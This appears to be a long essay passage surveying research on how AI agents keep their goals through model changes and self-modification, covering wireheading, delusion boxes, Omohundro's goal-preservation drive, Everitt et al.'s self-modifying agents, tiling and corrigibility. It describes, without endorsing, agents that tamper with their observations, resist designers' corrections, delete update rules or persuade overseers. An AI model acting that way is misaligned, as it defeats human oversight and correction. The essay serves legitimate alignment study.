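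One of them argued that it may not matter whether we say that the agent has changed its goal or that it has kept its goal and changed its beliefs about what the goal refers to. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, and an observer may be unable to tell which factor produced the result. For example, suppose the agent can make 100 litres in total, h of heavy water and l of light, and maximises

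0.9 · ln(h) + 0.1 · ln(l).

The agent will make 90 litres of heavy water and 10 of light. The 0.9 could be how much heavy water matters to the agent, or the probability that its goal refers to heavy water. The agent makes the same choice either way.

The difference does matter if the agent can find out more. Suppose it can make 100 litres of one kind of water, and only the right kind counts. If it is 90% sure that heavy water is right, it makes heavy water and expects 90 useful litres. If it could first find out for certain, it would expect 100, so it should be willing to give up as many as 10 litres of production to find out. An agent that simply values heavy water at 0.9 per litre and light water at 0.1 would also make heavy water, but it would give up nothing to find out, because its values don't depend on which kind is right. The other participant in the discussion made the related point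 that an agent that is unsure what its goal means may avoid irreversible actions that would gain a little on one interpretation and lose a lot on the other.

An agent can resolve this uncertainty only if something determines what the goal refers to. If its designers had one kind of water in mind, the agent can ask them. If they had never heard of deuterium, there may be no fact about which kind they meant, in which case learning more chemistry won't help.

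*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, a post labelled highly speculative, describes how such translations could distort a goal even when the agent tries to preserve it. For example, an agent trained on video games might want to grab a pixelated golden coin and then escape into the real world, where it has to restate its goal in terms of what it finds there. If the full restatement takes up too much memory, the agent might pursue a summary instead. If the summary leaves out something important or keeps an irrelevant detail of the game, the agent will pursue a slightly different goal. If the agent later translated the summary into a third model, it would carry the mistake over.

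### Goals about observations

A goal that refers only to observations avoids the crisis, because the agent's inputs stay the same kind of thing when its model changes. De Blanc points out that AIXI works this way. He finds the approach unsatisfactory because the designers care about the agent's effects on the world, and rewards are only a proxy for those effects.

Suppose the three-action agent's goal is for its camera to show a pond. Action 1 achieves this 80% of the time. If a fourth action hangs a photograph of a pond in front of the lens, the agent will take that action because it achieves the goal every time. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem in idealised agents modelled on AIXI. Each agent has a "delusion box", a device that all its observations pass through. At each step, the agent acts on the world and writes a program for the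 box, which can leave the observations unchanged or replace them.

Ring and Orseau argue that three of their four kinds of agent would use the box:

- A *reward-seeking* agent sets its reward to 1, the maximum. It does so no later than when its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, this threshold is 0.67, and if r is 0.9, it is 0.91.
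- A *goal-seeking* agent, whose goal is a condition on its observations, has the box produce the shortest series of observations that meets the condition.
- A *prediction-seeking* agent, which wants to predict its next observation correctly, has the box produce something predictable.

The fourth kind is a *knowledge-seeking* agent, which tries to get observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It learns little from a program it wrote itself, so an ideal version would not use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not claim to have proved all of them.

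The reward-seeking agent needs to falsify only its reward, so it can keep watching the rest of the world, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe, so they can no longer see the world. Researchers call this behaviour "wireheading", after rats that neglected to eat so they could keep activating a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes it with a function that turns the "inner" reward into the observed reward. If the agent alters its sensor to always report 1, the observed reward no longer carries any information about the inner reward.

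### Goals about a learned model

Hibbard intended his model-based utility functions to solve this problem. In his main example, the environment has three true-or-false variables. They usually run through a cycle of seven combinations, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent can see two of the variables, or it can use a delusion box to choose what it sees. It gets a utility of 1 when it correctly guesses the third variable and 0 when it doesn't.

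Once it has learned how the variables work, this agent doesn't use the box. Its utility depends on the hidden variable in its model, so it needs real observations to estimate that variable accurately. After 69 steps without them, there is about an even chance that the cycle has gone wrong at least once. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to observe. He also says that his examples don't prove that agents of this kind never delude themselves.

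The solution depends on a translation, because the designers can identify the third variable only as the one that the agent doesn't observe. This description wouldn't pick out a single variable if the agent's model contained two hidden variables or none. An agent that keeps learning may also later match the description with a different part of its model.

The agent also needs an accurate model. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. A commenter on the post *Save the princess* objects that the agent selects its model for how well it predicts observations, which doesn't guarantee that the model represents the valuable things correctly. For instance, if a camera can't distinguish a pond from a flooded car park, a model with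 one state for both could predict every picture correctly, but it would have no state that someone could use to specify the pond alone.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020) describes the difficulty for human values in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about how these things really are. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily. A false report that the friend is happy would not fulfill this hope, even if the person never found out the truth.

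The things people care about are variables in their models, and some of these variables correspond to nothing in the world. For example, someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, so a machine meant to help them can't just make them believe the ghosts are happy. It can't make the ghosts happy either, because ghosts don't exist. The pointers problem is to work out which features of the world, or of another agent's model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

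A machine that used the person's model would share the person's mistakes. If it used a better model of its own, that model might contain nothing the person's values apply to. Wentworth considers whether the machine could ask people what they value. If it showed them pictures of possible worlds to rank, they might overlook a genocide that appeared in none of the pictures, and the machine might conclude that they prefer genocides to stay out of the news. If it asked them to rank its possible actions instead, they would have to predict the consequences of those actions, and they might lack the concepts to understand them, as a premodern thinker might have lacked the concept of genetic engineering.

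The machine couldn't learn everything people care about from their behaviour either. Wentworth points out that someone may care about the happiness of people their actions will never affect, so none of their choices would reveal that they care. This problem is separate from the one Armstrong and Mindermann found, because it would remain even if the machine knew the person was perfectly rational.

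Wentworth is more optimistic about concepts such as "tree". Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree tells you something about the others. An alien with a very different model of the world could notice the same pattern, because it is useful for prediction.

### Concepts that survive translation

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turned this idea into a theorem. It responded to a problem, made famous by the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models can make the same predictions and have completely different internal structures. But in practice, people's concepts often match. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already narrowed down what it might refer to.

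The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each of them explains the connection between the two sets with a hidden variable of their own. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's variable contains enough information to calculate hers, without knowing what it is. They prove that she can be sure exactly when her variable Λ meets two conditions:

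- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either set of observations is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. Suppose X₁ describes the north half of a pond, X₂ describes the south half, and Λ is the water level. If each half alone reveals the water level, and the halves share no other information, the water level is a natural latent. Any variable that Bob uses to explain the connection between the halves must include the water level, because that is the information they share.

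Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use a complete description of the north half as his variable. This meets the mediation condition, because once he knows everything about the north half, he can't learn more about it from the south half. He must therefore be able to calculate Alice's variable from the north half alone. He could equally have used the south half, so that half must be enough too. If Alice cares about who owns the pond, and Bob can't work that out from either half alone, she has no guarantee that he can work it out from his variable.

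The conditions can also hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely, the two batches have the same median about 98% of the time, so either batch almost determines the other's median. The theorem then implies that the bias almost determines the median as well.

Their main example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can work it out from any large enough part of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the details of one part doesn't help us predict the details of a distant one. This suggests that de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent might be able to keep its goal when its model changes. If the new model makes the same predictions about the gas and explains how the parts are connected, it must contain enough information to calculate the temperature, even if it no longer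 includes atoms. The two models may differ in other ways.

The theorem applies to ontological crises only to a limited extent, because it requires identical predictions and agents usually change their models when the old ones predicted something wrongly. It also shows only that a translation exists. To use the translation, a specifier still has to find the variable in the agent's model and work out how to calculate the temperature from it. Many sets of observations also have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

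### The blueberry argument

In a comment on his essay, tsvibt argues that the parts of a mind that let it refer to something are hard to separate from its valuing of that thing. He imagines reaching out to pick some blueberries, and asks where in him the value is. The circuits that control his hands are adapted to the hands he has, and other circuits coordinate them with his eyes and correct his mistakes. His visual system has learned to notice blueberries, and his memory keeps track of where the nearest ones are. All of this would be different if he had different hands or had never picked blueberries.

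He argues that he can't like blueberries without knowing what they are, and he can't know what they are without interacting with them. This is his reply to the objection that the eyes and hands are only tools for getting the blueberries that a deeper part of the mind wants. He could have learned about blueberries just as well with different hands, if they were equally versatile, but something would have had to play the same role.

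The three-action agent can help test the objection. Suppose it uses a camera and a program that labels each picture "pond", "orchard" or "car park", and it keeps updating its nine probabilities. If somebody crosses the wires for actions 1 and 2, the agent will go to the wrong place until it has explored enough to learn that the command for action 2 now leads to the pond. It will then go to the pond as before, so the wires are only tools, as the objection claims.

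Suppose somebody leaves the wires alone and swaps the labels "pond" and "orchard" in the program that reads the pictures. The agent will learn that action 2 leads to something labelled "pond" 70% of the time, so it will start going to the orchard. More experience won't correct this, because each trip confirms its new probabilities. Experience would have corrected a false belief about where the actions lead, so in this respect swapping the labels is more like changing the goal, even though the utility table stays the same.

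The objection therefore holds for parts that the agent uses only to act, but not for parts that it uses to recognise what it has reached. Human hands do both, since people learn about fruit partly by picking it up and squeezing it. But someone who loses the use of their hands still wants blueberries, and can recognise them by sight, by taste or by asking someone. The supporting structure therefore needs some way of identifying blueberries, but it doesn't have to include hands. Having several ways to identify something also protects the goal. If the three-action agent could detect water by touch as well as with its camera, it would notice that the places labelled "pond" had become dry.

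Benson-Tilsen also argues that a general concept doesn't replace the particular experiences behind it. Maxwell's equations unify Faraday's experiments with electricity and magnetism, but anyone applying the equations to one of those experiments still has to connect them to its actual wires and magnets. Similarly, someone with an abstract concept of blueberries still needs a way to tell whether the thing in front of them is a blueberry.

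He thinks reference depends on future learning too. To refer to something is to be able to get to where it really is, through whatever lies in between, and to do that the mind may need ideas it doesn't have yet. Someone who likes blueberries may one day come across a pink variety, or a laboratory-grown fruit with the same taste, and have to decide whether it counts as a blueberry. Whoever specifies an agent that wants blueberries faces the same problem as the makers of the water agent. They can check how the agent classifies every fruit they know of, but they also need to know how it will classify fruits nobody has thought of.

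## How a goal stays in force when the agent can change itself

Suppose a machine in the car park rewrites the utility table of any agent that arrives there, giving the car park utility 1 and the other places 0. The three-action agent wants the pond, so once a day it takes action 1, which ends in the car park one time in ten. The chance that the machine has rewritten its table is 52% after a week and 96% after thirty days. Once that happens, the agent takes action 3 every day and reaches the pond one day in twenty.

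The original table determines where the agent goes at first, but not the agent's ultimate effects, because nothing prevents the table from being changed. The classical Cartesian agent doesn't have this problem, since by assumption nothing can change its table. In a real machine, the table is a pattern in a memory chip, and a fault, an outsider or the agent itself could change it.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

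Agents may protect their goals, which is one reason to expect goals to last. In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), Steve Omohundro argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He gave a short version of the argument in a talk that year, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). An agent judges every action by its present goal, including the action of changing that goal. If it changes the goal, its future self will work towards something else, so the present goal will usually be less well served. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them would then act against what it originally wanted.

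If the agent near the car park leaves the machine alone, it can expect to reach the pond on about 8.7 of the next thirty days. If it spends the first day dismantling the machine, it can expect 23.2 visits in the remaining twenty-nine. An agent that wants the pond and foresees this will dismantle the machine, even if nobody programmed it to care about its utility table.

Omohundro thinks denying an agent access to its own code won't protect its goal if the agent is capable and has a reason to change itself, because it will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. Even an agent with a built-in revulsion to altering its own code could build a second machine to do what it can't do itself. If he is right, a goal's survival depends mainly on whether the agent has a reason to change it.

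Sometimes it does. Omohundro describes three exceptions:

- The goal may refer to the stored goal itself. If an agent's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, it should set that function to zero.
- Storing the goal may be expensive. An agent with a huge utility table might delete entries that it never expects to use.
- A new goal may influence other agents. An agent that wants orchards could start to value punishing anyone who burns one, even when the punishment costs it orchards. If would-be arsonists can see the change, it may deter them.

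He considers the first two unlikely in practice and finds the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström also argue that an artificial general intelligence might have an instrumental reason to change its utility function.

In all three cases the agent still judges the change by its present goal, as Omohundro's argument assumes, but the change serves that goal. The new goal can outlast the reason for adopting it. The agent that came to value punishment will still value it after the last arsonist has left, because it now judges any further change by its new goal.

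### Three ways to evaluate the future

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent evaluates its future in a particular way. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) made this assumption precise in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and examined what happens without it. In their model, each of the agent's actions has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other lets the agent adopt any utility function or policy for the next step.

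A plan's value is the sum of the utilities at each step, with later ones counting for less:

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Each utility is between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is below 1. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 at the next step is worth 0.9 now, and a utility of 1 at every step from now on is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

When the agent can change itself, the formula doesn't specify which utility function to use or whose actions the agent should expect in the future. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how each answers these two questions.

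- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, and predicts its future actions as if its present policy would choose them, whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts its future actions from the policy that it will actually have after the change.

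Suppose we offer each of them a trade before its next trip. The three-action agent can keep its goal of reaching the pond, or replace it with a goal that gives every outcome a utility of 1. Under the new goal, all three actions would have the same expected utility, and we assume the agent would pick one at random. Its chance of reaching the pond would be (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.05)/3 = 0.35.

| | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Decision |
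|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 | 1 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0.35 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent compares the 0.8 it can expect now with the 1 its new table will give wherever it ends up. Everitt and colleagues prove that for such an agent, an optimal policy is to always switch to a utility function that gives 1 to everything. They describe a chess program that plays through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function by typing a command. The program can give itself a perfect score without winning a game. After that it may care only about preventing anyone from restoring the old function, which could make it hard to stop.

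The ignorant agent expects to go on taking action 1 after the change, so it sees no difference between changing and staying the same. It won't seek out harmful changes, but it has no reason to avoid them. It may damage itself by accident, as a Mars rover might by driving into a rock. Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed as if their actions could never affect the agents themselves are typically ignorant. The plain classical agent is therefore at risk if someone builds it in the real world without changing how it predicts its own future.

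Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro expected. If its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function in every situation it actually reaches. Hibbard had proved an earlier version of this result for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, so their agent can break ties in any way and will still make only harmless changes.

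A harmless change can look drastic. Suppose the three-action agent breaks ties by taking the lowest-numbered action instead of choosing at random. With a utility of 1 for every outcome, it would still take action 1 and reach the pond 80% of the time. A realistic agent would be indifferent to the trade, at least if it was sure action 1 would remain the best way to the pond. If it thought the actions' effects might change, it would refuse, because its future self would have no reason to switch actions.

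Everitt and colleagues describe the good performance of realistic agents as nearly tautological, since these agents maximise exactly what the paper uses to measure performance. Comparing the three agents is more informative. They can share the same utility table, the same nine probabilities and the same rule of choosing the highest number, yet the goal is safe only in the realistic agent. The supporting structure must therefore include how the agent evaluates its own future, which a specifier would miss by checking only how the planner treats ponds and orchards.

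The theorem assumes that the agent knows how each action would change it. It doesn't cover tampering with observations, so a realistic agent that wants its camera to show a pond could keep that goal forever and still hang a photograph of one in front of the lens.

A realistic agent also protects features of its goal that its designers might want to change. If they made a mistake in its utility function, it will resist correction. If they gave it a rule that replaces its goal as it learns more about what they want, it will have a reason to delete the rule. It may even stop exploring. If the three-action agent takes a random action one day in ten to check its model, it reaches the pond on 75.5% of days instead of 80%. When it is confident in its model, it gains by removing the random actions, although they might be its only way to discover that the model is wrong.

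### Small errors that grow

The realistic agent always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked whether an agent that makes small mistakes would still keep its goal. They found that whether it loses only a little depends on the kind of mistake.

They call an agent an ε-optimiser if the action it chooses is worth at most ε less than the best one available. When such an agent can modify itself, the value that it loses at step t, compared with continuing to use its original policy, can be as large as

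min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most an agent can ever obtain is worth 10, so the agent's mistakes cost at most a thousandth of that at the start. But the possible loss grows:

| Step | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 and later | 10 |

The growth comes from discounting. Suppose the agent adopts a policy that acts perfectly for 66 steps and then does nothing useful. From step 67 onwards it loses everything, but at the start that loss counts for only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096. This is less than 0.01, so an ε-optimiser may adopt such a policy. An agent that could not modify itself would still be an ε-optimiser at step 67 and would then make a new choice at most 0.01 worse than the best, but the self-modifying agent has replaced the part of itself that would have made that choice.

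The more heavily the agent discounts the future, the faster its performance can deteriorate. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the possible loss reaches its maximum, now 100, only at step 918.

Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that always choose the action they judge best but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. If each step's utility is wrong by at most 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, at any step. If its probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. Both limits are the same whether or not the agent can modify itself, because it never makes a change it judges to be worse, and its standards are nearly correct.

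A small error in specifying the goal may therefore be less dangerous than slight carelessness in how the agent pursues it. A careful agent with a slightly wrong goal will pursue that goal forever, but a careless one may start with exactly the right goal and end up pursuing something unrelated.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every careless agent will do so badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself completely at any time and that nobody corrects it. They also put a fixed limit on each error, whereas a real agent might make many tiny errors and a few large ones. For anyone who cares only about the discounted total, the agent still loses no more than 0.01 of it. The growth matters to people who added the discount factor only to make the calculation manageable, and to anyone asking about ultimate effects, since those are the effects that last.

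### A decision rule that replaces itself

An agent can also keep its goal but change how it pursues that goal. Causal decision theory is the rule that one should choose the action that would cause the best results on average. An agent that follows this rule may have a reason to get rid of it, even though the rule seems a natural part of how a goal is turned into effects.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor that is right, say, 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to take both.

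| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent's choice can no longer change what is in the opaque box. Whatever is there, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so an agent that follows causal decision theory takes both.

Now suppose the agent learns about the problem a day earlier, and the predictor will make its prediction tonight by reading the agent's program. If the agent leaves its program as it is, it will take both boxes, and the predictor will probably foresee this. The agent can then expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. If the agent rewrites its program so that it will take only the opaque box, it can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Rewriting the program tonight affects the prediction, so even by causal decision theory the change is worth making, with an expected gain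 of $979,000.

If the predictor had read the program yesterday, rewriting it today to take one box would change the agent's choice but not the prediction, and would cost the agent $1,000. The agent therefore has no reason to adopt a rule of always taking one box. It gains most from a rule that takes one box if the prediction is made after the rewrite and both boxes if it was made before. People call this rule "Son-of-CDT", where CDT stands for causal decision theory.

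tsvibt concludes that causal decision theory is not part of the supporting structure for this agent's goal. The agent of its own accord removes what made it a causal decision theorist, while its utility function, which values money, stays the same. Causal decision theory belongs instead to the goal-making process, because it plays a large part in producing Son-of-CDT, and Son-of-CDT is arguably the main element of the supporting structure. He compares the goal-making process to someone who climbs a ladder and then kicks it away. Once the supporting structure is in place, the agent would want the same thing even if it had come to be that way by a different route.

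One way to look for the structure that supports a goal is to see what an agent leaves unchanged when it is free to change itself. tsvibt sees efforts to clarify decision theory as attempts to isolate that structure. He admits that its boundary is unclear, and asks whether the process that invents democracy is part of what supports a society's goals, or whether that support begins only when people put democracy into practice.

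The answer may also depend on the agent's surroundings. An agent might keep causal decision theory forever if it never expects anyone to predict its behaviour and never needs to make a promise or a threat. Causal decision theory would then be a lasting part of the agent's structure in some worlds but only temporary in others.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that rewrites its decision rule has to judge whether its new self will choose well. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem for agents that rely on logical proof. It calls agents "tiling" if they approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which can approve similar agents in turn, like a pattern of tiles repeating across a floor.

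Proof is attractive here because small risks add up. An agent that makes a thousand changes to itself, each with a 99.9% chance of being safe, has only a 37% chance of making them all safely. Suppose an agent acts only after proving from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It wants to hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.

The agent can't check the successor's decisions one by one, because the successor will face situations that haven't arisen yet and may find proofs that the agent could not have found. It therefore needs a general guarantee that any action T proves safe really is safe. This seems like it should be easy to prove, since the agent already relies on T for its own decisions.

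Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system of axioms from proving a general guarantee that every statement it proves is true. The theorem applies to any system T strong enough to describe its own proofs. For any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. Let S be "switching off the reactor's cooling is safe". If T could prove the general guarantee, it could prove the guarantee for S, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that switching off the cooling is safe, even if it isn't. The same argument works for every statement, including 0 = 1, so T would prove everything and be useless.

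The agent can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, if T is strong enough to prove those axioms reliable. But that successor could approve only one with still weaker axioms, and so on. Each generation would trust less mathematics than the one before, when a self-improving system should trust more. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial solutions.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, but he didn't show that such agents would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some tiling results. In that paper, an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another moment if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if the agent's earlier selves trust its later selves with respect to changes that could remove those properties.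 Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem.

Their results concern updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent asks what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so a causal decision theorist refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore have had a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no such reason.

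An agent's decision rule can also affect whether its utility function survives, as in Omohundro's third exception. An agent that follows causal decision theory can't make a credible threat if carrying it out would leave it worse off, which is why it might give itself a new desire for punishment. An updateless agent could keep its original goal and still carry out the threat, because it would have wanted to commit to doing so.

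Demski and colleagues begin with a version of the theory that chooses a complete policy, one response for every possible observation, in a single calculation. They assume the world is fair, meaning that the agent's results depend only on its behaviour and not on how it produces that behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy behaves identically without it and therefore does equally well. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

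They find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that plans everything at once never has to trust a later self. Real agents have to do some of their thinking when a situation arises. An agent following an earlier version of the theory chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It knows which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability p, pressing green is worth $10(1 − p) and pressing red is worth $5p. It presses red if p is above two thirds, although both selves would do better if they both pressed green.

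If one rules out such failures, the one-response-at-a-time version also tiles. The agent need not know what its later self will do, as long as it knows the rule by which that self will decide. But the proof needs the strong assumptions that each self-modification changes only one response and that the agent can estimate how good its later choice will be without knowing which choice it is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They present the results as sketches and have not yet extended them to agents that are uncertain about the outcomes of their own calculations, as any real agent would be.

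### A mind that a human may modify

So far, an agent's goal has lasted because the agent had a reason to keep it. That reason becomes a problem if we want the agent to be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it. If the three-action agent wants the pond and a human changes its goal to the orchard, its chance of reaching the pond falls from 80% to 20%. A realistic agent would therefore accept any plan for avoiding the human that gave it a better than 20% chance of reaching the pond.

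The ignorant agent would not resist an edit to its table, since it expects to reach the pond 80% of the time either way. But it would be just as indifferent to a change that made it start resisting. To stay corrigible, an agent needs something that preserves its willingness to accept correction without preserving its current goal. Demski and colleagues note that showing a desirable property will last usually requires showing that everything it depends on will last too.

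Corrigibility has been described as a case of trust in which the AI does the trusting. On this view, when a human modifies the system, it should not want to interfere, whether by preventing the change, encouraging it or manipulating the human. This requires more than not resisting, because an agent that persuaded people that no edit was necessary would keep its goal as effectively as one that blocked the edit.

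tsvibt considers a strong mind that a human can modify in any way. If this mind has a goal element, he argues, its supporting structure extends across the mind and the human. Nothing inside the mind alone could explain why the goal survived the human's scrutiny, so nothing inside it alone is enough to make the goal determine the mind's ultimate effects.

Suppose a gardener wants the three-action agent to go to the orchard and checks its table every evening. If an outsider changes the table to favour the car park, the agent goes to the car park the next day, and the gardener changes the table back that evening. If the outsider instead persuades the gardener that the car park would be better, the change to the table lasts. The planner and the nine probabilities are the same in both cases. To predict where the agent will go in the long run, a specifier has to know what the gardener wants, how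 carefully she checks the table, and whether the agent would ever try to change her mind.

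## Minds whose values are not kept apart from their thinking

Most of the agents discussed so far keep their goal separate from their thinking, and the goal changes only when something overwrites it. People don't seem to work like this. Their aims change as they learn and argue, and they often see the change as an improvement.

### The wrapper-mind

In June 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist asked why people who write about AI safety nearly always assume the first arrangement. The post, *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, lists what they take for granted about an artificial general intelligence:

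- It has a single final goal.
- The goal is a fixed part of its structure, and nothing inside the system will ever change it.
- The outermost loop of its activity is a search for whatever best serves that goal, or the system at least behaves as if it were.
- That loop decides which of the system's abilities to use, and how to use them.
- The abilities aim at narrower goals, such as winning at chess, and they are the reason the system does anything well.
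- Nothing that happens among the abilities can alter the final goal, so control runs only downwards.

A system that wants paperclips may play excellent chess, but it doesn't use that goal to work out how to win. It uses the goal only in its outer loop, to decide when a game is worth playing. *Wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022), a second post from that month, calls a system with such a loop around its abilities a wrapper-mind. The classical agent is a wrapper-mind if nothing can change its utility table. The goal must be fixed, but it can be inconsistent. For example, an agent that forever preferred the pond to the orchard, the orchard to the car park and the car park to the pond would still be a wrapper-mind.

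Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the second post, compared wrapper-minds to people with tyrannical souls in Plato's *Republic*, in whom one desire rules all the others. He added that the ideas differ slightly, since Plato cared more that the ruler was a single desire, whereas a wrapper-mind's goal can be as complicated as you like, as long as learning and discussion can't change it.

Humans are nostalgebraist's main counterexample. Our goals change over time and we often let them, while a wrapper-mind would try to stop its goal from changing, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does. We can also plan, prove theorems and guess what others are thinking in the service of many different aims. So general abilities can work without a fixed goal in charge of them, at least up to the human level. (Whether more capable minds tend to turn into wrapper-minds is a separate dispute.)

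### Why caring might have to be revisable

The second post describes itself as "more poetic than argumentative", but one can extract an argument from it:

1. To care about a thing is to care about something on your map of the world.
2. You can revise your map, and sometimes have to add whole regions to it.
3. So your caring must be revisable too, or it would no longer be about the thing.
4. A wrapper-mind's goal is not revisable. It stays in the terms the mind used when the goal was set, with fixed rules for applying those terms later.
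5. So a wrapper-mind doesn't care about things in the way that people do.

The first premise resembles Benson-Tilsen's point that he couldn't value blueberries without being able to refer to them. The third is inspired by Cromwell's law, the advice never to give a factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because no evidence could then change your mind.

One of nostalgebraist's cases is a parent who loves a child "unconditionally". If the child dies, the parent doesn't love the corpse in the same way, although it is made of the same matter. If a machine turned the child's mind into Napoleon's, the parent might not love Napoleon. But the parent doesn't love only the mind the child has at age five, since the love continues as the child grows up. A parent who hears of the Napoleon machine may say, "I thought I loved my child no matter what, but I had never considered that."

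The other case is a person who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses (a kind of disordered magnet) at thirty. A wrapper-mind would keep the eight-year-old's goal and use the thirty-year-old's abilities to pursue it. It might realize that the goal was naive and confused, but it would not want to improve it.

These cases support different conclusions. The parent discovered that "my child" did not clearly cover every case, and settled a question that had never come up before. The three-action agent needed the same kind of revision when its pond turned out to be a pool and a hollow. But the child's goal gave way to a different one, since the child had never meant spin glasses by "spaceships".

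The premises about maps imply only the parent's kind of revision. An agent that redraws its map has to decide where its old terms now apply, but it doesn't follow that it must be able to drop a goal it still understands. Although people do drop such goals, an agent can care about something without being able to do so.

An agent that used de Blanc's method to carry its utilities over to a new model would reinterpret its goal, but it would still be a wrapper-mind because its designers had fixed the rule for doing so in advance. For humans, nostalgebraist expects any such set of fixed rules to drift away from what the person really values. Whether this happens depends on how flexible the rules can be.

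### A fixed goal that sends the agent to learn

Several readers replied that the rules can be very flexible. One commenter, Darcey, imagined a paperclip maximiser that has no built-in definition of a paperclip and must learn one from people. It might learn that a paperclip is something people use to hold sheets of paper together. It would then need people and paper to keep existing in order to have as many paperclips as possible, and it might make bigger clips if people began to clip thicker bundles. Darcey asked whether this would count as a wrapper-mind, but thought it a terrible design because people could redirect it by calling something else a paperclip.

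*A Testable Approach to AI Value Alignment* makes a related distinction between complete goals and goals that describe a property of the world whose details the agent has to discover. A standard paperclip maximiser has a complete goal, because it knows what counts as success. An agent with the second kind of goal could keep the same goal and still change what it pursues whenever its beliefs changed.

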